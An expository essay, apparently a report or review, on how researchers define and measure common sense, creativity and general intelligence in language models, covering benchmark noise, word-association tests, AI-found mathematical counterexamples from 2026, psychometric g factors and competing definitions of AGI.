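Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. Consensus is 0 when people split evenly on a claim and 1 when they all agree or all disagree with it. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 thought that most others would agree. That gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. Only 12 of 21 agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14.

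Plain facts about the physical world scored highest, while opinions and figures of speech scored lower. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people's age, education and politics made no significant difference to how closely they matched the majority, but those who were better at inferring what others think matched it more closely.

Whiting and Watts also asked how many beliefs a whole group shares. Nobody had rated all the claims, so they trained a statistical model to predict the missing answers, then looked for groups of people who gave the same responses to the same claims. According to Liu's reading of one of their charts, about 8 per cent of people shared a quarter of the claims in a sample of 50, and almost nobody shared half.

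These figures are good evidence that few people share a long list of beliefs, but weaker evidence about whether people agree on any single belief, such as that ice melts. The study deliberately used 50 claims that ranged from obvious to disputed. Sharing a quarter of them is also a demanding standard, because it means agreeing on about 13 claims at once. Even if 90 per cent of people gave the usual answer to each claim, and their answers were independent, only about 25 per cent would give the usual answer to all 13.

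### When a test allows only one answer

Most common-sense benchmarks mark one answer as correct and the rest as wrong. This is reasonable when the answer doesn't depend on what people think, such as whether a trophy fits in a suitcase. It is much less reasonable when the question is what most people would find sensible, because their judgments are then the standard. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, give the example of a social benchmark on which people score 90 per cent or less. Since other people supplied the correct answers, it is odd to say that the test-takers lack common sense on the questions they miss.

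Kejriwal and colleagues had several people label the same questions and measured how much the labels varied. The variation changed estimates of human performance by almost 10 per cent in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's by more than 4 per cent. A gap of two or three points between a model and "human level" may therefore depend on who labelled the questions. A benchmark of social judgement could avoid this problem by publishing the share of people who chose each answer and treating an even split as a disagreement.

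Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested 35 language models, most of them now well out of date, on the 4,407 claims without using an answer key. They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority's opinion. Twenty-five models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of people.

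This method measures shared belief rather than practical judgement. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that 80 per cent of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost marks for disagreeing, although it seems sensible to doubt a proverb while knowing that it is popular. Almost all the models scored significantly higher on claims about facts or the physical world alone.

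Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a population and compared how commonsensical each claim seemed to the simulated and the real people. The highest correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because each half had only about 12 ratings per claim, which makes its scores noisy. By the usual formula for combining two halves, the full sample has a reliability of 2 × 0.60 / 1.60, or 0.75. A model that reproduced the population's views exactly could then correlate with the full sample at √0.75, or about 0.87.

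### "It made a silly mistake, so it has no common sense"

Getting something obvious wrong doesn't show that a model has no common sense, though people often argue that it does. People with common sense make such mistakes too. People get about 8 per cent of Winograd schemas wrong, though the creators chose sentences that should be easy. Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, once misread a newspaper sentence about a novelist, Jim Powell, who had found letters from the Victorian writer George Meredith "to his great-great-grandmother". Davis took "his" to mean Meredith's, although hardly anyone can write letters to their own great-great-grandmother.

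We are lenient with Davis because we know that he gets such things right nearly all the time. When someone shares a model's mistake, we usually don't know how often the model gets such things right. A model that gets one everyday question in a thousand wrong will make a thousand mistakes in a million questions, enough to fill an article. A collection of mistakes is weak evidence about a model's common sense unless we also know how many questions it answered and how people would have done on them.

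Kocijan and colleagues make a better version of the argument. They accept that no person or computer is perfect, but object that AI systems of the time made mistakes that were too frequent and too serious for anyone to rely on them without a great deal of help. This claim is about how often a system fails, so researchers can test it, and it may stop being true as models improve. We also apply this standard to people, at least when we decide who should drive a car.

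A single mistake can still be a useful clue if it is followed up with related questions. The trophy question is easy for anyone who knows that an object won't fit in a container that is too small for it, and the same fact applies to a picture on a printed page and a quart of milk in a bottle. A model that gets the trophy wrong once and the other cases right has probably made a slip. But if it fails whenever something is too big for its container, however the question is worded, it lacks a piece of common sense that nearly everyone has, though it may have plenty of others.

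## Creativity

Tests of creativity tend to reward unusual answers, unlike tests of common sense, which reward the answer most people would give. An unusual answer can be useless, so psychologists usually require a creative answer to be useful as well as novel.

### New to whom, and valued by whom?

Most researchers use what Runco and Jaeger (2012) call the standard definition of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness, or novelty and value. By this definition, a proposal to build a bridge out of soup is not creative because it wouldn't work, and neither is an ordinary concrete bridge, because it isn't original. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* reports relative consensus on the definition but considerable disagreement about what creativity researchers are studying. For example, the definition doesn't specify whose standards of novelty and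 value apply.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has a creative idea in the personal sense but not the historical one, because people have known this for more than two thousand years. With people, personal novelty is often easier to establish than historical novelty, because we know roughly what they have been taught. It can be harder with a language model, because nobody has read all of the model's training text, and a metaphor that is new to the reader may be a copy. But an idea that nobody has had before wasn't in the training text either.

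Value also depends on who is judging. A joke in a wedding speech may delight the couple's friends and mean nothing to anyone else. When researchers ask people to rate a model's poems, those people's ratings determine whether the poems meet the value part of the definition, and other readers might rate them differently.

Boden also described three ways of arriving at a creative idea: combining familiar ideas, exploring a set of possibilities, and changing that set. A composer combines ideas by setting a folk tune to a jazz rhythm, explores by writing a new fugue within the rules for fugues, and changes the set by giving up keys. The line between exploring and changing depends on how one describes the set. Writing music without a key changes the set if it is described as tonal music, but only explores it if it is described as all possible sequences of notes.

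These definitions apply to ideas, and they are enough for someone who uses "creative" in the result sense. In the process sense, creativity also requires intention or judgement. If the wind knocks over a paint pot and leaves a beautiful pattern, the pattern is new and people may value it, but they don't call the wind creative. A painter who deliberately knocks over fifty pots and keeps the best canvas has exercised at least some judgement.

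### Unusual uses and unrelated words

Psychologists often measure creativity through divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied and novel answers to an open-ended question. J. P. Guilford's Alternative Uses Task gives people a limited time to list as many uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick. Researchers count the uses and often score their variety and originality. They may ask raters to judge originality or calculate it from how rare each use is. If 40 people in 100 suggest propping a door open and only one suggests grinding the brick into pigment, the pigment answer scores higher. Scoring by rarity measures novelty relative to the other people who took the test.

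The Divergent Association Task, from 2021, needs no raters. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program takes the first seven valid nouns and finds an embedding for each, the kind of list of numbers that Wulff and Mata used to compare questionnaires. It then calculates a distance for each of the 21 pairs:

distance = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the average distance, so it does not measure value. With only three words, similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would give distances of 90, 80 and 70, and a score of 80.

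### People against models

Language models did well on creativity tests early on. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people on the Divergent Association Task when it always chose the most probable next token. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) lists several other comparisons, including one from 2023 that put GPT-4 above 85 per cent of people on the same task but found it unreliable and repetitive. A much larger one compared several models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 did better than people at listing unrelated words, but people did better in creative writing, on a measure of how well a text brings distant ideas together.

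In another study by Hubert and colleagues, GPT-4 scored higher on average than people on the Alternative Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task. Whether an answer came from a person or from GPT-4 accounted for 51 per cent of the variance in scores on the first test and 16 per cent on the second. If the two groups were the same size, their averages differed by about two standard deviations on the first test and a little under 0.9 on the second.

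Other experiments have found that people do better than models. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the findings contradictory and attributes this mainly to differences in method. It also objects to treating "humans" as a single group, so it compares models with more creative and less creative people separately. A model might well do better than the average person but worse than a professional writer.

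### Does the score mean the same for a model?

There is good evidence that the Divergent Association Task measures something relevant to creativity in people. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle note in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) that people's scores correlate with their scores on older tests, such as the Alternative Uses Task, and stay fairly stable when they retake the test. Studies have also linked measures of this kind to what people create outside the laboratory.

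To check whether the test is valid for models, Nakajima and colleagues asked a range of models for 500 lists at each of up to three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They compared these with 500 lists of nouns that a program had drawn at random from a dictionary database. No family of models beat the random lists at any setting. Chen and Ding had also found that random lists generally scored highest, ahead of GPT-4, so the result doesn't seem to be due to the newer embeddings that Nakajima and colleagues used, which rare words distort less than the test's usual ones.

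Nakajima and colleagues conclude that the test is not a valid measure of creativity in models. The random lists alone don't quite establish this, because a person could also get a high score by opening a dictionary at random pages. We would call that cheating but keep using the test for everyone else. Someone who follows the instructions has to search their memory, notice that "fork" is too close to "spoon", and think of a less related word. The score is informative about people because they usually produce their lists this way.

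We don't know whether models do anything similar, so the human evidence may not apply to them. Researchers would have to show that, among models of similar size, those with higher scores also write more original stories or have better research ideas. The comparison with 100,000 people gives some reason for doubt, since GPT-4 led on the word lists but trailed in the writing. However, a formula based on distances between meanings scored the writing as well as the word lists, and readers might have judged the stories differently.

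Scores also depend on the prompt. Most model families did better on the Divergent Association Task when Nakajima and colleagues named the test and told them to maximise their score. The researchers treat this as a "non-creative" strategy, but trying hard to do well on a test doesn't make a person uncreative.

Nakajima and colleagues add a cue word in their own test. The model must list nouns that differ from one another but all relate to the cue, and the test scores both. For "unity", the now outdated Gemini 2.0 Flash listed words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller families of models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and were less novel. Requiring words to relate to the cue addresses the problem of random words, but being related is only a small part of being valuable. For example, "eat it" is a suggestion related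 to a brick, but a bad one. Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition of creativity partly because it is easy to measure.

### One good story, or a hundred similar ones

All these tests score one person or one model at a time. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) also looked at what a whole group produced. They asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Other people rated the stories written with AI ideas as more novel and more useful on average, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided.

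The two findings are compatible because they concern novelty relative to different things. Each rater sees a few stories and compares them with what they have read before. Suppose ten writers all get the idea of a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from the future. A reader who sees one of the stories may find it original, but an editor who has to fill an anthology with all ten will find them repetitive. An editor who needs only one story would still be right to prefer the AI-assisted group.

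Rarity scores on the Alternative Uses Task have the same ambiguity. If a model always suggests grinding the brick into pigment, an answer few people give, researchers will call it original when they compare its answers with people's and repetitive when they compare them with one another. This may explain how GPT-4 could outscore most people and still look repetitive in the 2023 study.

Doshi and Hauser tested people who used ideas from a model that is now old, but later work raises the same concern. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) attributes collective creativity to differences between people and argues that models can neither simulate nor sustain it. This claim is about groups, so it does not rule out that a single model output can be creative.

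### The unit distance problem

Two mathematical results from 2026 test the definitions better than lists of nouns do, because experts can check whether the ideas are new and whether they work.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more as n grows, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and Erdős conjectured that the same holds for any arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

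Nine mathematicians discuss the proof in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The obvious way to improve on it is to pick another number system and use more and more of its primes. Sawin explains that this leads back to Erdős's figure in any system, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an endless sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample, had considered this but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

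The mathematicians differ over how original this was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of suitable experts would have found a counterexample with similar effort, but adds that they had no particular reason to look for one. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the human solution of a closely related problem. But a short hint can still be surprising, and Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

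### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that turn each point into another point by means of polynomials. A number called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space locally. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then always undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

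(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone can check the result by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

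The map was much harder to find than to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map like this could have well over a thousand terms that vary from point to point, all of which have to cancel. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, which at this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust in total. Tao therefore thought the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

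Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, later derived essentially the same map using elementary mathematics. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he starts from a simplified version of the map's last coordinate and makes the simplest choice at each step. This shows that a person could have found the map without advanced theory, but he chose the starting point after seeing the original map.

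### Which senses of "creative" the results meet

| Sense | Unit distance | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| New to history | Yes | Yes |
| Valuable as an answer | Yes | Yes |
| Valuable as an explanation | To some extent | Little at first |
| Combines ideas | Yes | Unclear |
| Explores a set of possibilities | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the set | Disputed | Probably not |
| Involves judgement by the model | Probably | Unclear |

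Both results settled questions that mathematicians cared about, but mathematicians also value explanations. Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" on whether the unit distance proof improves our understanding of geometry. The proof shows that number theory matters more there than people had thought, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, says in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that one can check the map, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians soon supplied much of that story. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits others with finding an infinite family of counterexamples the next day and a geometric explanation within the week. Part of the map's value therefore comes from this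 later human work.

The unit distance proof clearly combines ideas, since it applies advanced number theory to a question about points in a plane. Whether it also changed the set of possibilities depends on which set is meant. Shankar writes that it changes Erdős's paradigm "quite a bit", while Bloom calls it a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction. Geometers had hardly considered the arrangements of points it uses, but number theorists already knew how to build the sequences of number systems, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The Jacobian counterexample overturned a belief, but it is a polynomial map, and mathematicians had defined the set of such maps long before. Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, describes the achievement as finding a good way through an enormous search space. That makes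 it exploration, which isn't necessarily a lesser form of creativity when the set is this large.

The evidence about judgement is better for the unit distance proof. OpenAI's model had no human help along the way. Shankar read its chain of thought and found that it went quickly through a vast number of ideas, mostly for building a counterexample, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. We would take the same notes from a mathematician as a sign of good judgement. Even if the chain of thought is an unreliable record, something must have separated the idea that worked from the many that didn't. Alpöge had not published the prompts or the model's output for the Jacobian counterexample when the first reports appeared. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the counterexample had taken more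 than a one-line prompt. Without the full exchange, we can't tell how much of the judgement was Alpöge's.

People chose both problems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions, though Gowers expects them to become good at it soon. This is a reason to doubt that mid-2026 models had every kind of mathematical creativity, but not to deny that their solutions were creative, since a doctoral student who solves a problem that a supervisor suggested still gets credit for the solution.

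## Intelligence and general intelligence

Intelligence is supposed to include reasoning, common sense and creativity, and it is harder to define than any of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions. Adding "general" doesn't make the word more precise. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern in test scores, while most AI researchers use it for a level of ability that a system may or may not have reached.

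### Three definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment could be a maze, a card game or a conversation, provided that it responds to each action with some information and a reward. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Here π is the system, or strictly its rule for choosing actions, and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the system can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one has a weight of 1/2,048.

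Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights matter because a system that excels in trivial worlds can outrank one that copes with a complicated world like ours. The measure is also hard to use. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the right value but never finish.

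François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, the first counts as more intelligent. A program gets little credit for playing well if its developers built in the strategy or relied on vast amounts of training data, because enough data can produce almost any skill.

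The psychological definition goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor, often called *g*, and give each person a score on it.

These definitions can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and that two systems earn these rewards:

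| Environment | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On Legg and Hutter's formula, A scores 0.60 and B about 0.53, so A is more intelligent. A psychologist might treat the environments as three tests that count equally towards the general factor. B would then have the higher average, 0.67 against 0.53. The table doesn't show which system is more intelligent on Chollet's definition, because that depends on how much each one already knew and how much it practised. If B had practised each environment a million times and A had never seen them, A would probably count as more intelligent.

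### Extracting a general factor

To find a general factor, a researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Some tests have a wider spread of scores than others, so the researcher subtracts each test's average and divides by its standard deviation. The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Finally, a computer looks for the weighted total of the tests that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this total the first principal component, and the share of the variance that it accounts for shows how strong the general factor is. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, then

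share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If three tests all correlate with one another at 0.6, the first principal component accounts for 2.2/3, or 73 per cent, of the variance. Three unrelated tests still give 33 per cent, so the share means little without the number of tests. Factor analysis, which allows for error in each test, usually gives a lower figure.

The strength of the general factor doesn't depend on how well the models do overall. If every model gained 30 points on every test, the factor would be just as strong, because the procedure starts by subtracting the average score on each test. A group of very weak models can therefore have a strong general factor. The factor is a property of the group, and a single model only has a score on it.

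This makes "general intelligence" easy to misuse. Ilić and Gignac (2024) note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that computer scientists generally use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean human-level ability. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier proposed that AGI should instead mean the pattern of positive correlations, which can occur at any level of ability. Treating a finding about these correlations as evidence that machines have reached human level would be a jingle fallacy.

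A general factor also doesn't show that one underlying ability causes all the scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that would explain it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores could correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

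### One factor or three

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it called comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024, removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, and analysed their scores on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people, and one general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

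Ilić and Gignac accepted a model with a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading, so it isn't quite accurate to summarise the two studies as "three factors" and "one factor", as people sometimes do. They had expected four abilities under a general one, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that model gave impossible results. A model with only one factor fitted poorly.

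The findings are also more compatible than they sound. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another, at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. If you treated them as three tests, a general factor would explain about 60 per cent of their variance. The number of factors a study reports depends partly on where the researchers stop the analysis and partly on which tests they include. Ilić and Gignac couldn't have found a language-modelling factor because they included no tests of pure text prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out more generally that such factors depend strongly on which models and benchmarks a researcher uses.

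Both studies have weaknesses. With only 29 models, Burnell and colleagues got a poor fit (0.70 on an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90), though they checked the result with a method better suited to small samples. Nine of the 12 tests in the 2024 study came from one collection of multiple-choice exams, MMLU, which probably made the scores correlate more strongly than they would across a wider selection of tests. Differences in model size inflate the correlations in both studies.

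The names of the factors may also mislead. HellaSwag was designed to test common sense. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Burnell labelled it domain knowledge, but it turned out to belong with the comprehension tasks. In the 2024 study it correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was used as a measure of reading and writing.

Later results are mixed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) again found a general factor, in 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer argues that the factor is weaker in newer models. On four benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning.

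Krakauer's explanation is that models have become more specialised. This may be right, but the last group had only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. Another possible explanation is that newer models all score near the top of the older benchmarks, and correlations between scores tend to fall when the scores hardly differ. When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release and kept the old ones in, the component never fell below 90 per cent.

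### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they aren't sure it is intelligence. It could instead be achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks, but many of the 12 tests covered school and professional subjects that were in the models' training data. None was a very good test of fluid reasoning.

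The psychologist Douglas Detterman wasn't impressed when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. As a challenge, he wanted experts to write a new set of IQ tests for machines. In the stricter version of the challenge, the programmers couldn't supply data or methods for the tests afterwards, so the program would have to organise the information for itself.

Vocabulary is useful in IQ tests for people because those of the same age and background have had roughly similar chances to learn words, so someone who knows more of them has probably learned more from the same experience. Knowledge doesn't support the same inference about two models if one trained on ten times as much text as the other. Kelley complained that intelligence and achievement tests for schoolchildren measured mostly the same thing. That complaint may therefore apply to models too, but with a different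 mixture of intelligence and achievement.

Krakauer wrongly reports that Ilić and Gignac decided in favour of achievement, but they wrote that the question "remains to be determined". Krakauer also expands their abbreviation AGA as "Artificial General Achievement", when the second A stands for ability. Readers can easily take an open question as settled when a label is misstated this way.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried to measure something closer to intelligence by adapting three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular mental abilities. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one. In the card-sorting test, the test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. In the spatial memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen any needlessly. The models received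 a full record of their earlier moves in this test because they would otherwise have had no memory of them.

The best models matched or beat people when the tests were in text, but did worse with pictures. GPT-5's score on one version of the box test rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got a text description as well as the picture, although the text contained nothing new. This suggests that GPT-5 could keep track of the boxes and that much of its trouble was in reading the picture. Haznitrama and colleagues, who ran the tests, conclude instead that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. The comparison with people is rough, because the researchers tested only 9 people on the text matrices and 11 on the other two tests.

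The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence that models have more than achievement. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was new, so it meets the novelty requirement in Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence. It doesn't settle whether the model is intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the model may have needed an enormous amount of training to produce it.

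### A machine with stored answers

All the evidence so far is about what models do. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of such evidence can prove that something is intelligent. His target was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person.

Block imagined programmers who list every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store in a machine only those in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and types the reply that comes next. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three messages, and so on. The machine would pass the test, although it only looks up replies. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence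 in the conversation belonged to the programmers.

Most people share this intuition, and if it is correct, sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. But nobody could build the machine. If the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, there would be 10^90 possible conversations after 30 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Anything small enough to exist must produce most of its replies in some other way, so a long and varied conversation can be very good evidence of intelligence even if it isn't proof. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this kind of reasoning in 2007 to defend a version of the Turing test.

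Block could accept this, because his argument only required the machine to be possible in principle. He was asking what intelligence is, while someone testing a real model wants to know whether that model is intelligent.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the machine would be highly intelligent if it had good stored responses for enough environments, because their formula scores an agent only by its rewards. It would also score very well on a general factor if its stored responses covered the tests. Chollet's is the only one of the three definitions that supports Block's conclusion that the machine is not intelligent, because the machine never learns and its programmers supplied all its skill.

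A language model is far too small to be Block's machine, but it can resemble one on a particular benchmark. A model that saw all the questions and answers in training needs to store very little to get full marks. Changing the questions can reveal this, just as Block's machine would fail if the conversation ran past its one-hour limit.

### Has AI reached general intelligence?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. A total of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new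 long-term memories.

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that language models already have general intelligence. They compare a model with an individual person and do not require perfection or mastery of every field, neither of which any individual has. They also do not require a model to think like a human.

Other definitions are based on economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" instead grades systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks.

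| Definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Levels of AGI" | Good performance over a wide range of tasks | Models were at "Emerging AGI", the first rung |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Not reached in 2025 |
| Economic definitions | Replacing human work, or high profits | Depends on evidence about jobs and earnings |
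| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to one person's | Already reached |

Aguilera Briones compared several of these families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim that AGI had arrived because models outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, but the table still shows the disagreement clearly. Two people could agree on every one of GPT-5's test scores and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because the disagreement is mainly about definitions rather than facts.

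Very similar definitions can also produce very different forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same experts gave even odds of the full automation of labour by 2116. Jobs seem unlikely to survive for 69 years after machines could do every part of them better and more cheaply, unless people preferred human workers or the law required them. The experts seem to have been responding partly to the wording, so this may be a jangle.

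As argued in *Nature*, we shouldn't demand more of a machine than of a person. But ordinary people share some abilities, even if none of them knows everything. Nearly all of them can learn something on Monday and still know it on Friday, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. A defender of the *Nature* argument could reply that Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but still had an above-average IQ. Nobody concluded that he had no general intelligence. But he needed other people to look after him, so a missing ability can matter a great deal in practice even when the term "general intelligence" still applies.

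Molaison is also a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because he could not have scored 100 per cent on their scale. They acknowledge that full marks represent a "highly proficient" person, not just anyone with a degree, and that the ten scores behind the total could reasonably be weighted differently. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 per cent, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

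Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for such gaps. Fourati uses a family of averages:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is a score, and p sets how far high scores can compensate for low ones. The formula gives the ordinary average when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p = −1. For scores of 100 and 4, the three means are 52, 20 and about 8. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24 per cent.

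This is a reasonable way to penalise gaps, but the exact figure isn't very meaningful. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number and gets a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. If the replacement were 1 per cent, the geometric mean would be about 39 per cent. Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's best score of about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. There is no reason the same percentage should mean the same thing on two such different scales.

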